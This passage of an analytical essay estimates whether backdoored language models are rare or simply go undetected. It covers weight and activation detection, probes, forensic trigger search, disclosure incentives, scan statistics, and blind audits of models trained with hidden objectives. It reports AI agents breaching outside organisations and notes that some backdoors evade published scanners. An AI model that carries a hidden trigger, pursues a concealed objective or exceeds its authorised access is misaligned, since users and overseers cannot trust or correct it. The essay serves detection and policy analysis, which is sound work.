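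Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, said in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that reliable detection requires comparing a model with its original weights, and that no scan can prove beyond doubt that a model is safe. Ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes to most of a model's weights, whereas Lazarus makes large changes to a few, so the edited neurons stand out when someone subtracts the original weights from the modified ones.

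Subtracting the original model's weights from the new model's works well against weight editing, but less well against malicious fine-tuning, which changes weights as broadly as legitimate fine-tuning does. Mada, for example, trained five models to add a line to Linux kernel fixes. Comparing their weights before and after would mostly have confirmed that somebody had trained them further, which an uploader would freely admit.

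Comparing the two models' activations, the numbers they compute while processing text, is more promising. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a narrow subject biases a model's activations, even in the first few tokens of unrelated text. When the researchers added the difference between the two models' activations to the model's activations, it produced text that resembled the fine-tuning data. An inspector could use this method to discover that a supposedly general coding model had trained heavily on Linux kernel patches. It is less clear that the method would detect a few hundred poisoned examples among a hundred thousand varied ones.

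Any comparison also requires an original that the inspector trusts. The earliest version of a model already contains the backdoor if poisoned documents entered the original training data or the developer planted it. A buyer can check that nobody has altered such a model since its release and still end up with a backdoored one.

### Who is able to look, and how many models anyone has examined

Nobody outside the company can run these checks on a closed model. Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a system that people use only through a website or an API. Outsiders can only send prompts and study the replies, and Goldwasser and her co-authors showed that a backdoor can be undetectable in principle under those conditions. In practice, a much cruder backdoor would probably go unnoticed too, because outsiders don't know the trigger. If an employee with access to the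 weights edited a closed model before release, the company would have to find the change itself.

Anyone can examine an open-weight model, but the published tests are small. Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned 60 models, and Zeng and colleagues examined 217. Düzgün's scan covered every public repository on Hugging Face but did not examine the weights. Neither Microsoft team reported anything close to a scan of a whole hub. According to the Russian press report *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), Microsoft was still developing automatic weight analysis and cryptographic signatures in November 2026 for models on Foundry, its platform for AI developers.

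Computing time may not be the main obstacle. Düzgün's scan included about 226,000 repositories with GGUF files. If each needed a two-hour audit, a thousand audits running at once would finish in about 19 days. That would be expensive, but a large company could afford it.

False alarms are a bigger problem. If the statistical detector for Lazarus wrongly flagged 9.7% of those repositories, somebody would have to clear nearly 22,000 clean models by hand. Even at Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 1.9%, there would be over 4,000. Most uploaders would say which model they started from, and comparing against that original would quickly clear many of the files that look edited. A hub would also have to repeat the work as people uploaded new models.

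A backdoored model on a public hub is currently unlikely to be inspected, even though someone who examined it would have a fair chance of finding some kinds of backdoor. This lack of inspection is usually the main reason an attempt would not become publicly known.

### Working back from a harmful output

If nobody inspects the model, discovery depends on the payload. Suppose an agent on a company's network sends a file of credentials to an unknown server. Zeng and colleagues recommend that companies log the commands an agent runs, the files it changes and its network traffic. Such logs would reveal the theft but not necessarily the trigger, which could be the date or a server name in the output of an earlier command. To find the trigger, investigators need everything the model had read up to that point, along with the exact model file, chat template and sampling settings.

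They would also reasonably suspect prompt injection first, since it is a much better-known way to hijack an agent. They would search what the agent had read for hidden instructions and find none, because harmless text can trigger a backdoor. They could then suspect the weights, but they could also conclude that the agent had read a malicious web page that somebody had since taken down, or that the model had made a bizarre mistake.

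Investigators who suspect the weights and have kept the full record can rerun the model on the same text in an isolated environment. If the payload appears every time, they can delete half of the text, run the model again and keep whichever half still triggers it. If a single passage is responsible, about 14 rounds would narrow 10,000 tokens to one or two.

An unreliable backdoor is harder to reproduce. If the payload appears only 7% of the time, as with one of Zhan and colleagues' backdoors after fine-tuning, an investigator would need around 42 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing it again. Someone who tried five times and saw nothing would probably attribute the original output to something else.

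Better tools exist in the laboratory. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, studied models with one billion and eight billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Using the models' internal features, the researchers could almost perfectly separate prompts with the trigger from similar prompts without it. However, they already knew the triggers, which an investigator would not.

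A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations as it runs, could flag a backdoor even if no one suspected the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that in tests on sleeper agents, probes ranked triggered cases above normal ones more than 99% of the time, even when researchers built the probes from general contrasts rather than from the trigger. It also warns that the signal may not carry over to other families of models, or to a backdoor that an attacker has trained to evade a known probe.

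A missing access check is much harder to trace than a stolen file. Suppose customer records leak, and engineers find that the billing system never checks who is asking for them. The code may be a year old. The version history shows who submitted it, but that developer may not remember whether a model wrote the function, and the prompt is probably gone. Even if somebody remembers that a model wrote it, one insecure function is weak evidence of a backdoor. In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code for 19% of requests that contained no sensitive words.

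To distinguish a backdoor from ordinary bad code, investigators would have to run similar requests with and without a suspected phrase and compare how often the resulting code is insecure. If the phrase raised that rate from 19% to 50%, about 35 runs of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. But investigators would first have to suspect the phrase "legacy billing", and the engineers' more urgent job is to add the check and find out who has the records.

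An attacker can make a backdoor harder to find by planting a weaker effect, but a careless attacker may plant one that causes flaws even without its trigger. When Bullwinkel and colleagues first repeated the original sleeper agent recipe, which links one year to secure code and another to insecure code, the models wrote vulnerable code in 40% to 70% of cases even when the prompt gave no year. A company that saw so many flaws would probably drop the model for writing bad code and never learn that it had a backdoor.

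### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

After the break-in by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face said that it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models. Engineers could check this without a backdoor scanner by comparing the hash of every hosted model with one recorded before the intrusion. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters even one weight. Ideally, the earlier record would come from outside the company, since an intruder with enough access might alter the company's own records.

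The company may have based its statement on engineers making this comparison for every file, or only on access logs that contained no sign of a change. Zeng and colleagues mention the intrusion in the introduction to their paper on tampering with weights, but they don't say there whether anyone checked the hosted files. It is therefore unclear how reassuring the statement is.

People who downloaded popular models before July can check for tampering by comparing the hashes of their copies with those of the files on the site today. If the hashes match, the intruder did not alter those files, though the uploader could still have planted a backdoor before publishing them.

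## Whether victims and finders would say so

An engineer who finds a backdoor in a company's model may tell a manager, and the public may never hear about it. This lowers P(disclosed), the last factor in *q*. If finders nearly always kept quiet, backdoor attacks could be fairly common without a single documented case. How likely finders are to keep quiet depends on who they are, because a developer, a customer, a hosting platform and an intelligence agency would risk very different things by disclosing a backdoor.

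### The developer of the model

Suppose a developer discovers before release that its coding model leaves out access checks whenever a request contains "legacy billing". The developer can delete the poisoned files, retrain and release a clean model. Customers have nothing to fix, so an announcement would mainly make them doubt the developer's other models and show copycats which trick nearly worked. If the model is already in use but its weights are private, the developer can replace it on its own servers without announcing it. A developer that has released the weights can't recall the copies, so it has a practical reason to warn people.

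If one developer found a backdoor, others would benefit from hearing about it, since they may have collected the same poisoned files and could search for them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, names antitrust concerns, liability and contracts among the legal barriers to this kind of sharing. It proposes a dedicated organisation through which AI companies could exchange reports. Companies could use it to warn each other without telling the public.

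The law does little to change this, because most reporting duties apply only after harm occurs. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to report serious incidents, which involve harms such as death, serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that a compromise alone does not trigger this duty. An ordinary coding model usually isn't a high-risk system anyway. Article 73 has applied since August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

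Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how. The code gives a developer five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights. An intruder's alteration of the weights would arguably count as such a breach. Training on poisoned documents collected from the web would count less clearly, and the Act's own definition of a serious incident still requires harm.

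California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes close to describing a backdoor attack. Its list of critical safety incidents includes unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The list also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. That might cover a backdoor that switched off a laboratory's safety controls, but probably not one that made a model write faulty billing code.

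New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach, with a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, so it probably has the same gap.

| Rule | Who must report | Does a backdoor found before harm count? | Would the public see the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | No | Not normally; it goes to national authorities |
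| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | Arguably, if an intruder altered the weights | Not normally; it goes to the AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Almost never | Only in anonymised annual summaries |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Probably not | Probably only in summary |
| US securities rules | Companies with publicly traded shares | Only if it matters to investors | Yes |

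Of the rules in the table, only the US securities rules make the report itself public. Since 2023 they have required a listed company to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The definition covers an unauthorised event that "jeopardizes" the company's systems or data, even if the company has suffered no loss. But a backdoor that engineers found and removed would seldom matter to a reasonable investor. A company that did file could leave out the trigger and the technical details, so its filing might not meet the fourth test for a confirmed attack.

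### What vendors accept from outsiders

Developers also hear about problems from outside researchers, if there is somewhere to report them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors taken from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. They found a policy or contact point for 168 vendors. The other 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability. About 40% of all vendors paid for valid reports.

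Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI risks in their policies. Piao and colleagues counted which kinds of problem these policies accepted and which they excluded:

| Kind of problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Supply chain | 4 | 1 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
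| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |

Vendors' reporting policies have no separate category for backdoors. The few vendors that mention poisoning would probably consider a report from somebody who had a trigger and evidence of poisoned data. But a customer who had noticed only that a model sometimes writes insecure code would be reporting insecure output, which more policies exclude than accept. Five vendors also reject problems that can't be reproduced reliably. After fine-tuning, one of Zhan and colleagues' backdoors fired only 7% of the time, so a report about such a model could easily fail that requirement.

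The policies may matter less than these numbers suggest. Piao and colleagues note that Cursor fixed flaws of this kind although its policy never mentions them. They also couldn't see inside private programmes. Model providers, the vendors with the most at stake, are better prepared than the rest, and only 8% of them had no reporting channel.

The study gives some reason to think that finders who report a problem may later be unable to talk about it. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% offered researchers some protection from legal action, compared with 18% of the other policies. A researcher without that protection might prefer to say nothing, especially if the work had broken the vendor's terms of use.

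### The company that uses the model

A company that loses customer records through a backdoored model has to deal with regulators and perhaps lawsuits. EU data protection law requires it to report most leaks of personal data and to describe the leak and its likely consequences. But the company could truthfully attribute the leak to "a missing access check in the billing system" without revealing that a model had written the faulty code.

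A victim company might want to publicly blame the model's developer, but it would then need to prove that the fault lay in the weights, which is expensive, and admit that its own staff had approved the code. Its contract with the developer may also restrict what it can publish. The logs may no longer exist, either. Pustozerova and colleagues note that EU rules require some AI systems' logs to be kept for at least six months, and a slow attack may continue after its early logs have been deleted.

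Surveys give some idea of how much goes unreported. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners anonymously for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, and 17.3% said somebody had got around one of their AI systems. Only five described an attack on the machine learning itself, and two of them described poisoning. One wrote vaguely of systems "being retrained to provide false outputs". The other said a partner's employees, who labelled training data and felt threatened by automation, had stalled or sabotaged the work.

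The sabotage comes closest to a neural backdoor, since insiders deliberately corrupted training data. But it made the models worse in general, and the respondent mentioned no trigger. The reply does show that people will report attacks that never made the news in an anonymous survey. Another nine replies were blank or too vague to classify, and one person declined to take part because of confidentiality. Some of these people may be concealing something more serious, though people also write "no details" when they are in a hurry.

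A sample of 139 is too small to rule out rare cases. If 2% of such practitioners had met a backdoor and recognised it, there would still be about a 6% chance that the survey included none of them. The respondents were also volunteers, and barely a third said they knew much about security.

*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combined earlier reports with newly collected ones into a database of 32 AI security incidents. Public accounts left out so much about the companies and their AI systems that the researchers couldn't properly study the attackers' motives. Many of the incidents came from neglect of ordinary security practices.

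Grosse and several co-authors then looked at why sharing is hard. In a position paper with figures up to June 2025, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues compared nine collections of AI incidents. Most drew on research papers and the press, and only the database of 32 took anonymous reports. Documenting an attack usually means letting others reproduce it, which may require sharing a confidential model or its training data. Teams within companies also tend to assume that another team is responsible, and with AI it is often unclear whether responsibility lies with the security staff or the people who built the model.

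One suggestion is that a company could disclose a flaw without revealing its secrets by showing the same weakness on a public model. This works for a flaw that many models share, such as a string that makes them repeat their training data. It doesn't work for a backdoor, because the trigger does nothing in a model that hasn't been poisoned. The victim would have to release the backdoored model or at least the poisoned examples. If the backdoored model is an open-weight model from a public hub, though, anyone can already download it, so the victim only has to name the file and the trigger.

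More recent figures suggest that many companies do keep quiet. HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) reports that 53% of the more than 500 security professionals surveyed admitted having withheld a breach report for fear of backlash, although 85% favoured mandatory disclosure. HiddenLayer sells protection for AI systems and benefits from alarming results, and the 53% figure doesn't show how many breaches each person hid or whether a model was to blame. In the same survey, 31% didn't know whether their organisation had suffered an AI security breach in the past year. Victims of a backdoor seem more likely to be unaware of the attack than to be withholding a report of it.

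### The platform that hosts it

A hub such as Hugging Face can remove a backdoored model within minutes. Publishing the reason would warn people who had already downloaded the model, but it would also publicize that the hub had been distributing it. The EU's Digital Services Act generally requires a hosting service to tell uploaders why it removed their content, but that notice would go to the attacker, not to the people who downloaded the model.

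The best-documented example of how platforms respond is Hugging Face's reply to a report of poisoned chat templates, described by Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (2025). An attacker could hide a poisoned template because Hugging Face's website showed only the template from the first GGUF file in a repository. Pillar reported the problem on 6 June 2025. Hugging Face asked for more information on 11 June and got it the same day. On 13 June it replied that this was a matter of how the site displayed templates and did not count as a vulnerability. It said it would make no immediate change but would consider the issue for future versions.

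LM Studio replied on 20 June, the day Pillar wrote to it, that users were responsible for reviewing models and downloading trusted ones.

These are Pillar's summaries, and Pillar sells a product that flags malicious templates. Hugging Face also had a point, since Pillar had shown that an attack was possible but had not reported one in progress. Still, its response seems inconsistent with its policy. Piao and colleagues count Hugging Face among the nine vendors most welcoming to AI reports, and quote its promise to watch for "new threat vectors". In 2026 Pillar was still complaining that nobody treated templates as security-relevant code. The timdedid uploads used templates to attack people 17 months after Pillar's first message.

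Pillar still published on 9 July, about a month after first writing to Hugging Face, and gave the platforms' answers as a reason. A platform can decline to act on a report, but it can do little to stop an outsider who already has the file from publishing. If Hugging Face's own staff found a backdoored model, however, they could remove it without explanation, and the public would depend on somebody noticing the removal and still having a copy.

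### An intelligence agency

Intelligence agencies have the strongest reasons for secrecy. Disclosing a backdoor would alert the attacker and might reveal how the agency found it. By staying quiet, the agency can watch which organisations the attacker targets. It might also use the backdoor for its own purposes, which an ordinary victim would have no reason to do.

Under the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017, officials weigh whether to disclose a security flaw the government has found or keep it for intelligence work. The policy favours disclosure in principle but allows exceptions, including for information from foreign partners. It is unclear whether the policy covers a backdoor planted in a model's weights. If it does, the public would normally learn only of the flaws that officials chose to disclose.

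But governments also like to embarrass their rivals. If a US agency proved that a Chinese company had hidden a payload in a popular open-weight model, the announcement could drive foreign customers away from all Chinese models. China has the same incentive to expose backdoors in American models. An agency would presumably be quieter about a backdoor in a model from its own country, because it could simply tell the company. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which focused on their security weaknesses and political bias but reported no planted backdoor. The center is not an intelligence agency, however, and its evaluators may have had no access to secret findings.

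### Laboratories that reported their own agents

In 2026, AI companies sometimes disclosed more than their incentives would suggest. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion within days, and OpenAI later published a technical report on its agents' part in it. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Companies that disclose such incidents might also disclose a backdoor if they found one.

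OpenAI was slower to tell the Australian government about the access to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government had a clear interest in knowing, but OpenAI waited weeks after learning of the access to tell it.

In all these incidents, the agents entered other organisations' systems. Those organisations might have found traces in their own logs, so the companies risked being exposed if they said nothing. A backdoor that a laboratory finds in its own unreleased model leaves no such traces elsewhere. ByteDance did not confirm that an intern had sabotaged its training runs until rumours had spread. The disclosures of 2026 are therefore fairly good evidence of how laboratories treat break-ins, but weaker evidence of how they would treat a poisoned model they had not released.

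### Researchers who gain from publishing

With open-weight models, the finder does not have to be any of these. Anyone can download the files, and security firms and academics build their reputations on what they find. The first confirmed neural backdoor attack would bring its finder a lot of attention. The discovery would also be easier to publish than most security findings, because the researcher needs nobody's permission to name a public file and its trigger.

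Researchers already publish much less than that. Düzgün described the five malicious repositories the day after scanning for them. CrowdStrike published its DeepSeek-R1 results even though it thought a planted backdoor the less likely explanation. James Hodgkinson of Splunk examined the templates of about 157,000 GGUF models as of January 2026. After removing duplicates, he had roughly 50 distinct templates worth inspecting. He found nothing malicious in them and wrote that up too, calling template poisoning "plausible but currently unexploited". (*Canary*, which did report malicious templates, disagrees, and it published as well.)

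Researchers who publish searches that found nothing are very unlikely to keep a real backdoor secret. Some might have to, if they found it while working for a client under a confidentiality agreement. Others may be waiting for a developer to fix the problem, which would keep a discovery from autumn 2026 secret but not one from 2024. A researcher who couldn't prove intent might also publish the finding as a strange flaw, as CrowdStrike did, so a real attack could already be public without anyone having recognised it as one.

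Silence could explain the lack of public cases if finders keep quiet often enough. As a rough estimate, if each finder independently had a 53% chance of keeping quiet, there would be only about a 4% chance that none of five finds became public. The 53% is a stand-in taken from HiddenLayer, where it is the share of people who have ever withheld a report. At 90%, the chance that none of twenty finds became public would still be about 12%. Finders aren't fully independent, since several may work for the same government or company, so collective silence is more likely than these figures suggest.

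Victims and finders could easily keep a handful of cases secret, and many more if all the cases were inside laboratories, ministries and companies with closed models. Their silence is a poor explanation for the lack of confirmed cases on public model hubs, where one researcher willing to talk could make a case public. Hardly anyone has scanned the weights of many models on those hubs, so few people could have found a backdoor and kept quiet about it.

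## What evidence would tell rare attacks from hidden ones

We would expect an empty public record if attackers hardly ever tried neural backdoors, but also if they tried often and their attacks went undetected or unreported. The higher the chance *q* that an attempted attack becomes a publicly confirmed case, the more strongly the empty record suggests that attempts are rare.

### How much an empty record proves

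Suppose attackers make *N* independent attempts, each with the same chance *q* of becoming public. One attempt stays out of the record with probability 1 − *q*. All of them stay out with that probability multiplied by itself *N* times, which for small *q* is almost exactly

P(no public case) ≈ e^(−*N* × *q*)

where e is about 2.718. The table compares a world with 2 attempts to a world with 100. The inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured either number.

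| *q* | Chance of no public case, 2 attempts | Chance of no public case, 100 attempts | How many times likelier silence is with 2 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.00005 | about 18,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.90 | 1.1 |

At *q* = 0.1, the absence of public cases is strong evidence that attacks are rare. A hundred attempts should have produced about ten public cases, so seeing none would be very unlikely. Someone who had thought 2 attempts and 100 attempts equally likely should now be practically certain that there were only 2. At *q* = 0.01 the same person should be about 73% confident of that, and at *q* = 0.001 about 52%, barely above the initial 50%.

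The absence of confirmed attacks rules out, at the usual 95% level, only totals above about 3/*q* attempts, which is 30 in the top row and 3,000 in the bottom row. Few people have inspected the weights of public models, so the lower two rows look more realistic to me than the optimistic top row, at least for backdoors that aren't obvious.

The formula depends only on the product of *N* and *q*, so ten attempts at *q* = 0.1 and a thousand at *q* = 0.001 both have a 37% chance of leaving the record empty. Someone sure that investigators would notice a backdoor will conclude from an empty record that there have been few attempts, while someone sure that there have been many attempts will conclude that investigators notice almost none of them. Both conclusions fit the formula, so deciding between them requires measuring *q* or *N* separately.

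### What stolen secrets and slow logins suggest about *q*

Software security researchers also have to estimate how many attacks go unseen, and some of them obtained a list of secret flaws from the people who held it. A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart, examined a private collection of more than 200 such flaws from 2002 to 2016. About 40% were still unknown to the public, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017).

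The flaws in the collection lasted 6.9 years on average. The Intercept (2017) reports that a quarter lasted a decade or more and another quarter less than 18 months, and that neither severity nor wide use led to earlier discovery. After one year, outsiders had found about 5.7% of a given stockpile, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*.

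If neural backdoors came to light at that speed, *q* would be about 0.057 after a year. The record would then still be empty 89% of the time after two attempts, but only 0.3% of the time after a hundred. If the comparison holds, the lack of confirmed cases is fairly strong evidence that there weren't a hundred attempts more than a year ago. Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, told Motherboard that the average life he sees is closer to one year, which would make the evidence stronger.

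I doubt the comparison holds up that well. Many people earn a living by searching popular software for flaws, but almost nobody does the same for model weights. Someone who rediscovers a software flaw can report it without showing that anybody put it there, whereas confirming a backdoor attack requires proof of intent. Both differences lower *q*. A third raises it, because a stockpiled flaw does nothing until somebody uses it, while a released backdoor may activate in front of a witness.

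Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* calls the RAND data set small and possibly idiosyncratic. It also objects that the study measured how often flaws become public, while its critics care about how often rival spies find them in secret. For backdoors, though, the rate of publication is the relevant measure.

Data on a zero-day attack usually appear only after somebody discovers it, so Bilge and Dumitras, in *Before We Knew It*, searched old records for past attacks. They took flaws that had since become public, identified the malicious files that exploited them, and checked when each one first appeared in the security company Symantec's records of files on customers' computers. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, and *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013) reports that nobody had previously known of any such attack on 11 of them. The attacks lasted 312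 days on average, and Dark Reading's *Zero-Day Attacks Long-Lived, Presage Mass Exploitation* gives a range from 19 days to 30 months.

Before anyone searched the archives, the public knew of 7 of the 18 cases, which gives a measured *q* of about 0.4. At that rate, the chance that ten attempts would all stay out of the public record is less than 1%. But the search could only find attacks on flaws that were eventually disclosed, so the true *q* was lower by an unknown amount. Nobody could repeat the search for neural backdoors today, because it has to start from a list of known cases.

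### XZ Utils

People on both sides often cite the 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) reports that version 5.6.0, from late February, and version 5.6.1, from 9 March, both contained malicious code that could compromise SSH, the usual way to log in to a remote server. Most of that code was in two compressed files disguised as test data. Another piece existed only in the packaged releases, so a person reading the public repository would have seen nothing wrong. The payload ran only commands signed with a key that the attacker held, so no tester could have triggered it by guessing.

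A software engineer found the backdoor anyway. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, describes "a few odd symptoms" over several weeks: SSH logins were using a lot of processor time, and a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. He first suspected that someone had tampered with the copy distributed by Debian, a version of Linux, then traced the problem to XZ itself. He published on 29 March, about five weeks after the first bad release.

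The XZ case makes hidden backdoors look easier to find than they are in models. The XZ code slowed every login because it had to do extra work. A language model does the same multiplications whether or not its weights contain a trigger, so a backdoored model is no slower than a clean one. Tracing the XZ backdoor was also far easier because the project's history recorded who changed what, and a file of weights has no such record. Freund could point to a specific change, and he reasoned that the person who made it was either involved or had a badly compromised computer. He thought the second explanation less likely because the same person had discussed the "fixes" on several mailing lists. In a reply the same day, Delalande (2024), in *Re*, hoped that a recent series of Linux kernel patches involving that person would get extra scrutiny.

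The XZ backdoor shows that somebody was willing to put serious effort into secretly compromising software that others would install. We can't infer much from it about how many such attempts succeed, because a similar backdoor that slowed logins less might still be running undetected.

### Chips with nothing wrong with them

The closest relative of a neural backdoor is the hardware trojan, a malicious change to a chip's circuitry that waits for a rare trigger. *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB* (Krieg, 2023) states that no real incident had been reported, although researchers had spent more than a decade building examples and detectors. According to Tech Design Forums' *Hardware trojan attacks and countermeasures*, all known trojans were backdoors that the chips' own designers had added and not secured well enough against outsiders.

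In the most famous accusation, Bloomberg reported in October 2018 that motherboards from the American company Super Micro carried tiny chips for stealing data. Three months later, an outside investigator said it had found no evidence of them, according to Semiconductor Engineering.

The lack of confirmed attacks is a bit more surprising for models than for chips, because the usual explanations for chips work less well for models. Krieg assumes an attacker who is a highly skilled chip engineer with access to the design files, whereas anyone can backdoor an open-weight model for under $100 from an anonymous account. Hardware trojans may also escape notice because hardly anyone can take a modern chip apart, but open weights are public and anyone can run tests on them. The hardware case also suggests that waiting won't do much to settle whether attacks are rare or hidden. Researchers were publishing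 attack scenarios by 2009, and fourteen years later Krieg was still complaining that the field rested on assumptions.

### What an empty scan would prove

A scan doesn't depend on victims noticing anything, so it gets round most of the factors in *q*. Suppose someone picks *m* models at random from a hub where a share *p* of the models are backdoored, and scans them with a method of sensitivity *s* (the share of backdoored models that it flags). Each scanned model is both backdoored and flagged with probability *p* × *s*, so the chance of finding nothing is about e^(−*m* × *p* × *s*). That falls to 5% when *m* × *p* × *s* is about 3. After a scan with no finding, the 95% upper bound on the share of backdoored models is therefore

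*p* < 3 / (*m* × *s*)

A clean scan of 10,000 models would put the upper bound on the share with backdoors at 0.04% if the scanner catches 80% of backdoors, and at 0.3% if it catches 10%. Across Hugging Face's roughly 226,000 repositories of GGUF files, that would still allow for about 85 backdoored repositories at the 80% catch rate and about 680 at the 10% rate.

Attacks on model hubs are rare. The Malspark scan found malicious templates or attached malware in about one GGUF repository in 45,000. If neural backdoors were equally rare, a scan of 10,000 models at 80% sensitivity would find none about 84% of the time. Ruling out a rate that low would take a scan of about 170,000 models at the same sensitivity, or 1.4 million at 10% sensitivity, which is several times the number of GGUF repositories Hugging Face had.

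False alarms make the result harder to use. With a false positive rate of 1%, scanning 10,000 models produces about 100 alarms on clean models. If 4 of the 10,000 are backdoored, a scanner with 80% sensitivity adds about 3 real ones. Investigators have to resolve all 103 before reporting that the scan found nothing. If they drop every alarm they can't explain, they may drop the real ones, and the effective sensitivity becomes *s* times the chance that they confirm a true backdoor. If a scanner flags 80% of backdoors and investigators recover the trigger for 42% of those, the effective sensitivity is about 34%, and the bound for 10,000 models rises from 0.04% to 0.09%.

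The 42% comes from *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, by Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who planted simple triggers themselves and knew the payload. A standard method that searches for a prompt producing the payload never recovered the planted trigger, because it kept finding ordinary jailbreaks. The researchers' variant, which also rewarded prompts for shifting the model's internal refusal signal, found more effective jailbreaks but not the trigger. The best method, which measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights involved in refusing requests, reached 42%.

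### Why laboratory sensitivity may not carry over

All of this arithmetic needs a value for *s*, and researchers nearly always measure *s* on backdoors that they planted.

Hughes and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and found that the usual methods of planting a backdoor damage the model in ways that a buyer might notice. Scores on three general benchmarks hardly moved, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, shifted by between −7.5 and +10 points. The models also became easier to jailbreak. When the researchers tried thousands of tokens on models with a backdoor that lifts refusals, many tokens besides the planted trigger also worked, and in one model the planted trigger ranked only in the middle of the tokens tried. Such a model is easy to recognise as odd. An attacker who wanted companies to adopt a backdoored model would have a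 reason to avoid these side effects, so that model would be harder to detect than the ones the researchers trained.

They go further and claim that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. A model has countless harmless rules that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a request begins with "Respond Spanish:", so an open-ended search will turn up far too many of them. The claim seems too strong in general, because Microsoft's scanner recovered triggers without knowing the payload, though a subtler attack might not leak the text the scanner needs.

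Chip researchers had the same problem. For years they tested their detectors on a collection of sample trojans called TrustHUB. Krieg checked whether 83 of them worked as specified, did harm, stayed hidden and survived the process that turns a design into a circuit. Only three met all four requirements. One sample leaked an encryption key as promised but came with five files that the clean design lacked, so an engineer comparing the two folders would have spotted it at once. A detector's high score on the other 80 might therefore say very little about whether it could catch a realistic trojan.

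There are already hints that model backdoors can evade detection. The forum post *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* describes a new way of building a backdoor without the statistical traces that detectors look for. It reports that every published scanner that would run on the organisers' language model missed the backdoor, and that a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious. The organisers' results are unverified, and they had a prize to advertise.

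The bias can also run the other way. The people who have attacked model hubs so far were not especially careful, and one left the attack's backup files in a test account. A criminal who spends an afternoon and $100 on a backdoor will probably follow a published recipe and make a model much like the ones researchers have scanned. Published sensitivities may be about right for that criminal's model but far too high for an intelligence agency's.

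### Blind trials

A fairer measurement requires one group to try to hide a behaviour and another to search for it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a trial in 2025. They gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers, and four teams investigated the model with auditing tools. Three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

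That is encouraging, but three successes out of only four teams are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 20% and 99%. The objective also wasn't a neural backdoor in the sense used here, since it could affect any answer and needed no trigger. Because the model did have a hidden objective, the game doesn't measure how often the same teams would have reported one in a clean model.

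Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger version that anyone can rerun. They planted 14 behaviours in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using four training methods for each, and had an AI agent investigate the 56 resulting models. The agent could make ten guesses per model and succeeded if any was right. Its success rate depended on both the behaviour and the training method. It averaged 51.3% when the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had lighter training against confessing, but 22.2% when the model had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Measuring *s* on only the easier kind would therefore overestimate it for the harder kind by a factor of more than two, and the researchers warn that nobody knows which kind future models will resemble.

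One model had a planted behaviour close to a neural backdoor, giving only positive feedback to users from Anthropic and behaving normally with everyone else. Ordinary questioning rarely exposed this, but making the model write the user's side of the conversation exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic. Microsoft's scanner starts with much the same method, so the method seems to work on more than one kind of hidden behaviour.

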